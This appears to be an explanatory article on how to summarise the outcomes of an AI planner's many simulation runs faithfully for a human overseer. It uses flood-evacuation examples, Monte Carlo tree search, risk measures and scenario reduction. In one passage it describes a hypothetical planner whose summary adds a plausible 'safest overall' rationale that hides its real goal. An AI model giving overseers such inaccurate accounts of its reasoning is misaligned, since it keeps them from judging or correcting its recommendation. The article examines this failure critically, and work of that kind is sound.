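# Faithful Summaries of AI Plans Tested Against Many Simulated Scenarios

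## What does a planner that simulates thousands of outcomes produce, and what does its overseer see?

A faithful summary of an AI plan is a short account that gives a reader the same relevant expectations as the full set of simulations behind the plan would. The planner is an AI system that compares possible plans by simulating how each might turn out, then recommends one. The overseer is the person or body that must approve, change or reject the recommendation. By then the planner may have simulated tens of thousands of outcomes, and the overseer will usually read about a page on them.

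That gap would remain even if the overseer received everything the planner produced. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) wrote that people need summaries when approving a system's strategy, among other occasions, and that a system could meet far more situations than a person can review. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati add, in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, that giving a user the planner's entire working does not explain the plan, because the user cannot do the planner's reasoning. A person or program therefore has to choose what the summary includes.

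### Runs, scenarios and distributions

The basic method is Monte Carlo simulation. It needs a model of the world, which is a program that takes a plan and some starting conditions and works out step by step what follows. Some inputs are uncertain, such as how fast a flood warning spreads or whether a driver will risk a flooded road. For each of these, the modeller supplies a range of values with their probabilities. In one run, the program draws a value from each range, simulates the plan to the end and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times with new draws, and the average result is the plan's score.

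LifeSim, a US government model of flood deaths, works this way. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Welcome to LifeSim* recommends looking at the distribution of results rather than any single result, because the distribution better shows what drives the losses. *Assessing the impact of early warning and evacuation on human losses* (Silva, Eleutério and colleagues, 2025) uses LifeSim to simulate the July 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr Valley, which killed 134 people. In each run, the program randomly draws how quickly the warning spreads and how quickly people respond. It then simulates the traffic of those who leave, which slows as the roads fill, and works out whom the water reaches. It assigns each person in danger a fatality rate, based on records of past floods, and a random number between 0 and 1. The person survives if the number is higher than the rate.

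Silva and colleagues found that 2,000 runs were enough for the results to stabilise. With the warnings people actually received in 2021, the median run had 152 deaths. Half the runs had between 140 and 162 deaths, and the full range was 99 to 202. The true toll in the modelled stretch of the valley was 118, which is within that range but well below the median.

In this study, the scenario is the set of starting assumptions about how the water rose and how warnings went out in 2021. A run is one simulation under those assumptions, with its own random draws and its own death toll. The outcome distribution is how often each death toll occurred across all the runs. When Silva and colleagues assumed fast warnings and a well-trained population, they changed the scenario, and the middle half of the distribution dropped to between 22 and 39 deaths. A reader who sees "202 deaths" in one sentence and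 "about 30 deaths" in another cannot tell from the numbers alone that part of the difference comes from bad luck and the rest from better warnings.

The modeller decides what counts as a scenario and what the program draws at random. LifeSim never draws the flood at random, so extra runs of one scenario can't show how the number of deaths depends on the flood. Anyone who wants to try a different flood has to enter it as a separate alternative. Silva and colleagues did one such test, lowering the water by 0.46 metres everywhere, and the median fell from 152 deaths to 126.

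### How a tree search spends its runs

A computer can easily simulate two plans a few thousand times each. But an evacuation plan is a series of choices, such as which district leaves first, which lanes to reverse, and when to stop sending cars out and tell people to climb to the upper floors. Ten choices with four options each make more than a million plans. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers devised in 2006 for the board game Go, handles this by using most of its runs on the options that look promising so far.

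The present situation is the root of the tree. Each option is a branch, and it leads to a node, the situation that follows from taking it, where new branches begin. Every node carries a count of visits and a count of wins. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, divides each round of the search into four steps:

1. Selection. The program starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each node taking the branch with the highest selection score, until it reaches a node with an option it has not tried.
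2. Expansion. It adds that option to the tree as a new node.
3. Simulation. It plays on from there to the end, in the simplest version by choosing at random, and notes the result.
4. Updating. It adds a visit to every node on the path back to the root, and a win too if the run ended well.

The usual selection score for a branch $j$ is

$$\frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $w_j$ is the branch's wins, $n_j$ its visits, $n$ the visits to the node above it, and $C$ a constant that the designer sets. The left-hand term is the branch's success rate. The right-hand term is large for a branch with few visits, so that the search comes back to it eventually.

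An option that does badly at first can wait a long time for another try. In Plaat's example, the search chooses between two options, a and b. It tries a and wins, then tries b and loses. With $C$ set to 1, a now scores 1.83 and b scores 0.83, so the search tries a again in the third round and wins. If we continue the arithmetic and assume that a wins every time, that one loss keeps b from being tried again until the eleventh round.

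Plaat puts a typical search at 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. When time runs out, Plaat's rule is to choose the option with the most visits, because a high average may rest on a few lucky runs. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give the other common rule, choosing the option with the best average so far. The two rules probably pick the same option after a long search but may differ after a short one, so "the best option found" in a summary could mean either the most visited option or the one with the best average.

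The search produces a large table of counts. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to answer questions about such searches. For every node, it saves the number of visits, the estimated value, the available actions and the situations that followed. In one example, a simulated agent must cross a grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole. For one step to the left, the record shows 363 visits and an average value of −0.733, compared with −0.761 and −0.789 for two alternatives. Lu and colleagues observe that users often see only the chosen action or raw figures like these, which don't explain why the alternatives were worse.

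The figures also don't show how few runs some of them are based on. Plaat imagines two slot machines, one that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 and one that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second pays twice as much per play on average, but there is about a 90% chance that it will pay nothing in 50 plays. Rare disasters can be missed in the same way. If a plan fails badly in 3 runs out of 100, a branch with 20 visits has a better than even chance of showing no bad failures. Lu and colleagues' system orders extra runs for a thinly explored branch, but only when a user asks about it.

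### Two evacuation plans

Suppose a river is rising towards a town, and the quickest way out is over a bridge. *Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (2025) describes a similar bottleneck in Copenhagen, where all motor traffic from a flood-prone island to the Danish mainland must cross a few bridges. For the town, Plan A sends everyone across the bridge. Plan B sends part of the traffic along a slower inland road, where some people always run out of time. The planner simulates each plan 10,000 times under one scenario, drawing at random in each run whether the bridge closes early.

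| People stranded | Runs of Plan A | Runs of Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,200 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 9,700 |
| 150 | 0 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 0 |

The 300 runs in which Plan A strands 2,000 people are those in which the bridge closes early.

The planner recommends Plan A because its operators told it to maximise the share of runs in which nobody is left stranded. That share is 82 per cent for A and zero for B. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planners with a similar rule, which rank plans by the probability of reaching the goal and use cost only to break ties. Under a rule like that, a run with 40 people stranded and a run with 2,000 stranded count equally as failures.

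The most common outcome of a plan is the one that turns up in more runs than any other. For A it is 0 people stranded and for B it is 50, so on this measure the planner chose well. The mean is the total over all runs divided by the number of runs:

$$\text{A: } \frac{8{,}200 \times 0 + 1{,}500 \times 40 + 300 \times 2{,}000}{10{,}000} = 66 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{9{,}700 \times 50 + 300 \times 150}{10{,}000} = 53$$

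B is now ahead because of A's tail, the rare and extreme part of its outcome distribution. Those 300 runs are 3 per cent of the total but account for 91 per cent of A's mean. No run of Plan A strands 66 people or a number close to 66, so an overseer who pictures 66 people on a riverbank is picturing something that never happened in the simulation.

Chance probably doesn't explain why A's mean is higher than B's. A's mean would fall to B's 53 if the bridge had closed early in 235 runs instead of 300, but chance typically moves a count of 300 by only about 17 in either direction. A mistaken assumption about how often the bridge closes could easily account for a drop from 300 to 235.

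The overseer needs more than the mean. Plan A strands 66 people on average, but a plan that strands exactly 66 every time would have the same mean and call for quite different preparations. American levee regulation had a related problem. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis and Uncertainty in Flood Damage Reduction Studies* (2000) reports that officials certified levees on the mean of a simulated yearly flood probability and ignored the uncertainty around it. After several years, some of those levees turned out to give inadequate protection by the standard of the older rule, and the agencies dropped the criterion.

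A standard chart doesn't help much either. LifeSim shows its users box-and-whisker plots, in which the box spans the middle half of the runs. For Plan A that box would collapse to a line at zero, and for Plan B to a line at 50. The 2,000 would appear as the tip of a whisker or a stray dot, depending on the drawing convention. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Viewing LifeSim Results* explains that the software also stores a short result for every run. A user who spots an odd result can have the program repeat that run with the same random numbers and save the details, down to the movements of each group of evacuees. A stored record like this, written by the simulator and not by the author of the summary, is called a run log. For the two evacuation plans it would hold 20,000 results.

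A tree search with the same goal would have left much less to examine. If each run scores 1 when nobody is stranded and 0 otherwise, and $C$ is 1, the selection formula sends only about 13 of 10,000 runs to Plan B. The tree would then show a value near 0.82 for A and 0 for B. It would not contain the number 2,000, because the search adds up wins, so a planner that keeps only the tree discards the information the overseer most needs.

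With the full run log in hand, a writer could still give the overseer any of these accounts of Plan A:

> Plan A gets everyone out in 82 per cent of runs, and leaves no more than 40 people stranded in 97 per cent.

> Plan A strands 66 people on average. The alternative, Plan B, strands 53.

> If the bridge closes early, Plan A strands 2,000 people. That happened in 300 of 10,000 runs.

Every figure matches the log. An overseer who reads about the 82 per cent will probably approve the plan, while one who reads the two averages has reason to prefer Plan B. An overseer who reads about the bridge might well send the plan back and ask for something that neither version contains, such as boats on the near bank or an earlier start.

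If there were only five different outcomes, the writer could print the whole table and let the overseer decide. Real simulations produce too many outcomes for that. Each run of an evacuation has its own death toll, traffic jams and list of districts that got out late, and few of the 10,000 runs will match. Amir and colleagues ask that a summary be short, cover the situations its reader is likely to care about, and give some idea of how likely each one is. All three accounts of Plan A are short and contain a situation that somebody would care about, so choosing which one to give the overseer requires some further test.

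## What would make a short account faithful to thousands of runs?

An account of Plan A can be faithful to the runs, to the planner's reason for recommending the plan, and to the world. It is faithful to the runs if an overseer who opens the run log finds each outcome about as often as the account led them to expect. A planner can easily report every outcome correctly and still invent a reason for its choice. Even a perfect account of the runs can mislead about the world, since a real bridge may close more often than the simulated one.

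### Forecasting the next run

Suppose the overseer has to forecast one more run of Plan A, the 10,001st. If someone who has read only the summary would give the same forecast as someone who has studied the whole log, the summary has lost nothing that matters for forecasting.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, turn this idea into a definition. Their subject is language models, which may answer the same question differently each time, and they want a single piece of text that stands for all the answers. With simulated outcomes in place of answers, a summary is ideal if

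$$I(A;B) = I(S;B)$$

In this equation, $A$ is the set of outcomes sampled so far, $B$ is one fresh outcome from the same simulator, and $S$ is the summary; $A$ and $B$ do not refer to the two plans here. $I$ stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left-hand side is how much a reader can learn about the next outcome from all the runs, and the right-hand side is how much they can learn about it from the summary. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that the two sides are equal exactly when the runs and the summary lead to the same forecast, a property that statisticians call predictive sufficiency.

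The definition only works if the reader starts out not knowing something, such as how often the simulated bridge closes. A reader who already knew every probability in the simulator would learn nothing from the log, so both sides of the definition would be zero and a blank page would count as an ideal summary.

None of the three accounts of Plan A passes. An average of 66 fits countless distributions. The account with the 82 and 97 per cent leaves the reader to guess whether the remaining runs strand 41 people or the whole town, and the account of the bridge covers 300 runs and ignores the other 9,700. This sentence would pass:

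> In 10,000 runs, Plan A stranded nobody 8,200 times, 40 people 1,500 times and 2,000 people 300 times.

A sentence that gives the number of closures and the number of runs leaves out only the order of the runs, which doesn't help in forecasting because each run is a separate random draw. The sentence should include the number of runs because the forecast depends on it. A reader who starts by treating every closure rate as equally likely should put the chance of a closure in the next run at 3.0 per cent after 300 closures in 10,000 runs, but at 3.9 per cent after 3 in 100.

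A summary can satisfy the mutual information equation and still mislead an overseer. Suppose the planner divided every number of stranded people by ten. The equation would still hold, because a reader who knew about the trick could multiply by ten, but an overseer who didn't know would read 200 where the log has 2,000. A usable test therefore needs a reader who takes the words literally. SelfReflect, the metric that Kirchhof and colleagues build on their definition, uses a language model as that reader. The definition also doesn't require brevity, since the complete log satisfies it.

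### Choosing the same plan

Overseers need to pick a plan and rarely need to forecast a run. Under a weaker standard, a summary is faithful if an overseer would pick the same plan from it as from the full runs.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to company reports. Two small language models classified a section from each of 300 quarterly filings as supporting a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company, then did the same using a summary about 4 per cent as long. The classification changed for 31.5 per cent of the filings. Repeating the test with the full text changed it for only 7 per cent, so most of the changes came from the summaries rather than from inconsistency in the models.

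"Choose Plan B" would meet the standard for an overseer who wants as few people stranded as possible on average, but it's a poor summary because the overseer can't tell how much worse the alternative would be. *Task-Sufficient Contraction* (Armstrong, 2026) distinguishes a message that identifies only the best action from a fuller one that also preserves how much worse every other action is. For this overseer, the fuller message would add only that Plan A strands 13 more people on average.

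A different overseer may need different numbers. Suppose that everyone left stranded drowns, and that the decision falls to either the mayor or the fire chief. The mayor wants the best chance that nobody dies. The fire chief wants the fewest deaths on average. Each of them reads this:

> Plan A gets everyone out in 82 per cent of runs. Plan B never does.

The mayor picks Plan A from the summary and would pick it from the full log too, so the summary meets the standard for the mayor. The fire chief, who has only the summary, also picks Plan A, but would have picked Plan B from the full log because it averages 53 deaths to Plan A's 66. If the summary gave only those two averages, the fire chief would correctly choose Plan B, but the mayor would probably choose it too, even though people die in every run under that plan.

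Reading the mayor's summary more carefully would not have helped the fire chief, because the summary merges runs with 40 deaths and runs with 2,000 deaths. Sevetlidis (2026) proves in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* that a representation reduced to exactly what one goal requires is inadequate for any goal that needs finer distinctions. For example, a program that only has to pick the more likely of two labels can treat a 51 per cent case and a 99 per cent case alike, and nobody can then recover the two probabilities from the label.

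An overseer can pick the right plan and still misjudge how much the choice matters. Suppose a minister dreads large disasters and so squares the number of deaths in each run before averaging. The minister would choose Plan B whether shown the two averages or the log. But Plan A is about a quarter worse by the averages and 39 times worse by the minister's own measure, so a minister who had seen only the averages might give up Plan B for some minor convenience.

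### False statements, omissions and wrong weights

Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate how a summary can fail with a language model asked to name the main city of France. Its sampled answers are mostly Paris, with some Toulouse and Marseille. A summary that mentions only Paris leaves out the other two cities. One that adds that Orléans was once the capital misrepresents the answers, even if the history is correct, because none of them included that claim. A summary that lists all three cities as equally likely gets their relative frequencies wrong.

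A summary of Plan A that says "never more than 40 people stranded" is false, and one that leaves out the runs with 2,000 people stranded is incomplete. "Plan A may strand nobody, 40 people or 2,000" is complete and correct about the possible outcomes, but it leaves out how often each occurs, and the most common is 27 times as frequent as the least common.

A summary can also give subjects the wrong weight by giving them too much or too little space. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) includes a test in which an older summarising program picked 10 of 75 comments by citizens on how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. All 10 were genuine, but the summary left out infrastructure and transit, which made up 21 per cent of the comments, and gave half its space to urban planning and the environment, which made up 16 per cent.

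A short account will probably represent rare outcomes least well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model tested represented minority opinions less well than the rest. Rare outcomes are also a small minority of runs. The comparison is loose, since a model might pick out a disaster more readily than an unusual opinion.

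How much a failure matters depends on the decision. Omitting the 2,000 would change the fire chief's mind, but writing 80 per cent instead of 82 would change nobody's, even though it is false. In Lee and colleagues' study, the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret the headline results made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent in the summaries. When the researchers restored this missing context to summaries that had changed the verdict, the original verdict returned in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when they added the same number of other omitted facts. Lost context therefore explains some of the changed verdicts, but most stayed changed after it was restored.

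### Can any short account be faithful?

One objection is that a page can't be faithful to 10,000 runs because something always gets lost. A theorem in *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) gives a strong form of this objection. A summary that has to serve every decision anyone might later face must be sufficient in the classical sense, meaning that once a reader has it, the rest of the data holds no further evidence about whatever is unknown. (Predictive sufficiency is weaker, as *Generative Distribution Embeddings* (2025) explains, because it concerns only new outcomes.) If every possible result is evidence for something slightly different, the only sufficient summary is the complete data, possibly in another form.

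The theorem isn't a problem for the simplified example, where three counts replace 10,000 results without loss. But in a real simulation hardly any two runs match, and any of the differences could change somebody's decision.

But no overseer faces every possible decision. De Heide notes that shorter summaries may be enough for a limited range of decisions, or where approximate answers will do. Armstrong gives the example of a weather forecast. It can't predict whether a particular gust will dislodge a roof tile, but its average wind speed is enough for a controller deciding whether to shut down a wind turbine. So whether a summary is faithful depends on which question it has to answer.

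That also applies to the forecasting standard, because somebody has to decide what counts as an outcome. The sentence with the three counts gives a perfect forecast of the number of people stranded, but it doesn't mention the bridge, so an overseer can't learn from it whether boats would help. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems' internal models of their surroundings, whose information may be good enough for prediction but not for choosing actions. Armstrong's results also assume a fixed list of actions. An overseer who can change a plan has no such list, and therefore needs to know what caused the bad outcomes as well as how common they were.

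Accepting approximate answers resolves much of the remaining difficulty. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) address a similar objection to explanations of AI decisions. They argue that any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", and researchers should ask whether an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful.

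We can calculate what a summary must include for the fire chief to pick the right plan. It could leave out the 1,500 runs with 40 deaths, and Plan A would still average 60 deaths to Plan B's 53. But if the writer rounds the share of runs with 2,000 deaths from 3 per cent down to 2, Plan A's average falls to 46 and the fire chief chooses it by mistake.

### The planner's reason

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a decision, which is different from matching outcomes. They call it plausible if people find it convincing, and an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. The difference is hard to measure in language models because researchers can't observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers rely on indirect tests, which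 are based on different assumptions.

The evacuation planner is an easier case because its operators wrote down its goal. Suppose its summary gives the complete outcome distributions for both plans, then adds: "Having weighed these outcomes, the planner recommends Plan A as the safest overall." The figures are faithful to the runs, but the added sentence hides that the planner's goal did not depend on how many people were stranded. If the closed bridge had stranded 20,000 people instead of 2,000, Plan A's average would have been 606, and the planner would still have recommended it.

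An overseer who doesn't know this might see the 3 per cent, assume the planner had judged the risk acceptable, and defer to it. An overseer who does would give the recommendation no weight on that point and want the goal changed before the next flood.

The language model that writes the account can also add a reason that isn't in the record. In the example of the agent on slippery ice, Lu and colleagues' model attributed the step left to its having the highest average value, which matches the record. It then added a paragraph headed "Risk Avoidance". That may be a fair interpretation, since a fall presumably lowers the average, but a basic tree search has no separate step for avoiding risk. The explanation also covered only two alternatives, and Lu and colleagues point out that a user couldn't tell whether the program had ruled out the rest, barely explored them or just failed to mention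 them.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether people judge a plan better when they see the reasons for it as well as its expected outcomes. Their 99 participants judged whether a delivery robot's route was the best for a given set of priorities. Everyone saw the route with its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw one to three alternative routes and the trade-off that led the robot to reject each one. These explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8.

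The hard cases were those in which the robot had planned for different priorities from the participant's. In those cases, according to the fitted model, a typical participant was right about 44 per cent of the time without the explanation, which is worse than chance, and about 75 per cent of the time with it. Participants were no less confident in these cases than in the others. The explanations also included the outcomes of the rejected routes, so the improvement can't be credited to the reasons alone.

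*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to isolating the reasons. Participants tried to work out the priorities of simulated drivers and Pacman players. Some watched clips of the behaviour, and others saw still images with bars showing how much each type of reward contributed to the value the agent expected. One driver valued speeding up at 8 points and changing lanes at 5. Of the participants who watched clips, 18 or 26 per cent identified this preference, depending on how the researchers had chosen the clips, compared with 44 or 55 per cent of those who saw the bars. Across all the drivers, people with the bars did better but were no more confident or satisfied than people without them, so an overseer's sense of understanding a plan is a poor sign that the summary included the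 reason for it.

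## Which runs should the summary describe?

A page has room for only a few numbers or runs, so the writer needs a rule for choosing them. The choice of rule determines which of the two evacuation plans looks better. All figures in this table are numbers of people stranded.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common run | 0 | 50 | A |
| Run at the 95th percentile | 40 | 50 | A |
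| Average of all runs | 66 | 53 | B |
| Average of the worst 5 per cent | 1,216 | 110 | B |
| Worst run | 2,000 | 150 | B |

### One number for each plan

The most common run shows the overseer what to expect on an ordinary night but leaves out everything else. Which run counts as most common also depends on how the writer groups the results, since few runs of a real simulation match exactly. If the writer sorts them into bands 100 people wide, Plan A and Plan B look the same, because each has 97 per cent of its runs in the lowest band.

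The average does count the 2,000, and at the right weight, but an overseer can't see it in the figure of 66.

The worst run shows how bad things can get but not how often. If the bridge had closed early in one run instead of 300, Plan A's worst run would still strand 2,000 people, but the plan's average would be about 6 and the fire chief ought to choose it. The worst run also depends on the number of runs, since extra runs can make it worse but never better. This matters when a planner uses tree search, which gives most of the runs to the leading option. Such a search would give Plan B 13 runs. There is about a two in three chance that none of them would strand 150 people, in which case B's worst run would strand 50.

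The average of the worst 5 per cent is a compromise between the average and the worst run. Finance calls it conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall. To calculate it, the writer first sorts the 10,000 runs from best to worst and finds the 9,500th. For Plan A that run strands 40 people. This cut-off is the plain value at risk, and it has an obvious defect: it would still be 40 if an early closure stranded 20,000 people instead of 2,000. Conditional value at risk averages the 500 runs beyond the cut-off:

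$$\text{A: } \frac{300 \times 2{,}000 + 200 \times 40}{500} = 1{,}216 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{300 \times 150 + 200 \times 50}{500} = 110$$

The average includes only 200 of Plan A's 1,500 runs with 40 people stranded, because the cut-off falls in the middle of that block of identical results. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, by Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, describes the measure as a weighted average of the value at risk and the losses beyond it, which here is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,216. The Fields Institute's *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls this splitting the atom of probability at the cut-off. Without the split, averaging only the runs worse than the cut-off gives 2,000, and averaging every run at least as bad as the cut-off gives 367.

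Plain value at risk can also mislead anyone who adds up the figures for several plans. Suppose two towns each follow Plan A, and their bridges close independently. Each town can report that it strands no more than 40 people in 95 per cent of runs, and a regional official might add these to get 80. But the chance that at least one bridge closes is 5.9 per cent, so the 95th percentile for the two towns together is 2,000. Conditional value at risk for combined risks never exceeds the sum of the separate figures, which is part of the meaning of "coherent", the Fields Institute page's term for it. In January 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market risk rules to capture the tail.

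Conditional value at risk also has weaknesses. Like the average, 1,216 is not the result of any single run. The figure depends heavily on the percentage the writer chooses. Plan A's worst 1 per cent averages 2,000, its worst 10 per cent 628 and its worst 20 per cent 330. The measure also needs many runs. In a batch of 100, the worst 5 per cent is five runs, and about one batch in 21 would contain no early closure, so the writer would report a conditional value at risk of 40.

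### A few runs with weights

Instead of giving a number, the writer can describe two or three actual runs and attach a weight to each. Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that chooses plans under uncertainty, has a method for picking them called scenario reduction. The field calls every possible future a scenario, and for the evacuation plans the scenarios are the results of the runs. The method was originally meant to save computing time, because an optimiser may not finish if it has to consider thousands of scenarios. But a summary writer also needs a short list that represents a long one with as little distortion as possible.

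The usual measure of distortion is the Kantorovich distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance. Rujeerapaiboon, Schindler and colleagues (2017), in *Scenario Reduction Revisited*, explain it in terms of transport. Turning the full distribution into the short one requires moving the probability of every dropped result to a result that stays. Each move is measured by the amount of probability times the distance it travels, and the Kantorovich distance is the smallest possible total.

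Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch (2003), in *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming*, proved that the cheapest way is also the obvious one. Each dropped result hands its probability to the nearest result that stays. If $p_i$ is the probability of a dropped result $x_i$, and $x_j$ stands for the results the writer keeps, the distance is

$$D = \sum_{i\ \text{dropped}} p_i \, \min_{j\ \text{kept}} |x_i - x_j|$$

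Plan A has three results, so there are three ways to keep two of them.

| Results kept | Weights | Distance from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2,000 | 97% and 3% | 0.15 × 40 = 6 |
| 40 and 2,000 | 97% and 3% | 0.82 × 40 = 32.8 |
| 0 and 40 | 82% and 18% | 0.03 × 1,960 = 58.8 |

A writer who keeps the two most frequent results, 0 and 40, makes the worst possible choice and leaves out the disaster. The best pair is 0 and 2,000. Military planners who report the most likely and the most dangerous enemy action would choose the same two runs, though they would not give the weights.

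The writer still has to word the result carefully. "Few or no people are stranded in 97 per cent of runs" would be true, but "nobody is stranded in 97 per cent of runs" would be false, because the 97 per cent includes the 1,500 runs with 40 people stranded.

With 10,000 different results there are far too many possible short lists to try them all, and finding the best one is a hard computing problem. Dupačová and colleagues offer two shortcuts:

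- Forward selection starts with the best single result and keeps adding whichever one reduces the distance most. For Plan A it picks 0, which leaves a distance of 66. Adding 40 would bring that down to 58.8 and adding 2,000 would bring it down to 6, so it adds 2,000.
- Backward reduction starts with everything and deletes whichever result is cheapest to move. For Plan A that is the 40, at a cost of 6.

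Both shortcuts find the best pair here, but that isn't guaranteed. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues show that the standard shortcut can do worse than the best list by any factor, and they give a slower method whose error has a limit. They also compare lists of real results with lists of invented ones, such as the average of a group of similar runs. Using only real results at most doubles the distance. That seems acceptable for a summary, because the overseer can look up a real run in the log.

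Dupačová and colleagues tested their methods for choosing a short list on 729 hourly forecasts of electricity demand, each covering a week. They measured the remaining distance as a percentage of what the best single forecast would leave. Keeping about half the forecasts left roughly 10 per cent, and keeping ten forecasts left about 50 per cent. With three, which is probably as many as fit on a page, the best of their methods left 64 per cent. For Plan A, two runs leave only 9 per cent, but its runs differ in a single number, while the forecasts differ in more than a hundred.

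There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Take a set of $n$ runs that all lie within a distance of 1 from some centre, and replace them with the best $m$ points. Using a version of the distance based on squares, Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues prove that in the worst case the remaining distance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{n-1}}$$

For three points in place of 10,000 runs, this is 0.9999, compared with at most 1 for a single point at the centre. They find signs that this worst case is close to normal when runs differ in many respects. So a writer can't expect to find three runs that represent 10,000 in every respect, though three can represent the number of people stranded quite well.

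### Rare disasters and the choice of distance

Scenario reduction kept Plan A's disaster because it happened in 3 per cent of runs, which is not very rare. Suppose the bridge had closed early in only 30 runs, and nobody had been stranded in the other 270. Dropping the 2,000 would then add an error of 0.003 × 1,960 = 5.88, slightly less than the 6 from dropping the 40, so the method would keep 0 and 40. The summary would omit the disaster even though those 30 runs contained half of all the people stranded.

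The arithmetic comes out this way because the distance counts one run that is wrong by 1,960 people the same as 49 runs that are each wrong by 40. Anyone who thinks the large disaster is worse than that needs a different distance. Dupačová and colleagues allow for several, including one that multiplies the gap between two results by the larger of them. The distance from 40 to 0 is then 40 × 40 = 1,600, and the distance from 2,000 to 40 is 1,960 × 2,000 = 3.92 million. With this distance, the method would keep the 2,000 even if it had happened in only one run out of 10,000.

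The mayor, who only wants the best chance that nobody dies, needs a different kind of summary. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming with respect to discrepancy distances* (Henrion, Küchler and Römisch, 2007) covers problems like this, where a plan has to meet a requirement with a certain probability. It compares the probabilities that the full set and the short list give to the same events. By that standard, the pair 0 and 40 is the better summary of Plan A, because it gets no event's probability wrong by more than 3 percentage points. The pair 0 and 2,000 overstates by 15 points the chance that nobody is left behind. However, a fire chief who saw only the mayor's best pair would not learn about the disaster.

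### The conditions under which a plan fails

An overseer who might order boats needs to know what the bad runs have in common, and a weighted pair doesn't show this. In the 2000s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a method called scenario discovery to find it. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes the method's purpose as finding the conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. In this method, a "scenario" is a set of such conditions.

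Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) describe the procedure in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*. The analyst runs a simulation many times, varying all the uncertain inputs, and marks the runs that miss the goal. An algorithm then searches for input ranges that the marked runs share.

The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with all the runs and repeatedly peels off a thin slice, such as the tenth of the runs with the lowest river level. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal most raises the proportion of failures among the remaining runs. When peeling no longer helps, it tries putting slices back. The result is a "box", which a writer can describe as a short list of conditions, such as a river above a certain height and a warning after a certain hour.

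Two measures show how good a box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside it. Density is the share of runs inside it that are failures. Enlarging the box usually raises coverage and lowers density.

For Plan A, an analyst might mark every run with more than 100 people stranded. The condition "the bridge closes early" then has a coverage and a density of 100 per cent, which real cases rarely achieve. If the analyst instead marks every run in which anyone is stranded, density stays at 100 per cent but coverage drops to 17 per cent, because the bridge does not close early in 1,500 of the 1,800 marked runs. The summary should therefore state where the analyst drew the line between success and failure.

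The overseer also can't observe the early closure in advance. Suppose the river passes a warning mark before midnight in 360 runs, and the bridge closes early in 270 of them. As a predictor of early closure, the mark has a coverage of 90 per cent and a density of 75 per cent. An overseer who sends boats only when the river passes the mark would send them needlessly in 90 runs and have none ready in 30 runs where the bridge closes early.

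EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows the trade-off with real data. It repeats Bryant and Robert Lempert's 2010 analysis of 882 runs of a biomass energy model, 89 of which were failures. The last box PRIM reached by peeling contained only failures, but it needed conditions on six inputs and covered only half of the failures. An earlier, larger box needed four conditions. One of those was not statistically significant, and dropping it leaves a fairly simple description: biomass is scarce, the fallback is expensive, and demand responds weakly to price. That box contains 95 runs, 68 of them failures, so its coverage is 76 per cent and its density 72 per cent.

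The program searched for a second box to describe the other 21 failures and found none that was good enough. A summary that gave only the three conditions would wrongly suggest that the plan is safe whenever they don't hold, although nearly a quarter of the failures happened elsewhere.

According to Lempert (2020), PRIM offers many alternative boxes, each with its own mix of coverage, density and ease of interpretation. The user chooses among them and so decides how to trade one measure against another. Two people could therefore describe the same failures differently, and both be correct.

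The share of failures in a box also depends on how the analyst spread the runs, so a density of 72 per cent doesn't necessarily mean a 72 per cent chance of failure. Analysts often use scenario discovery when nobody knows the probabilities, and spread their runs across all the possible inputs. In the evacuation example the planner draws each input with its estimated probability, so the figures can serve as probabilities if the estimates are right.

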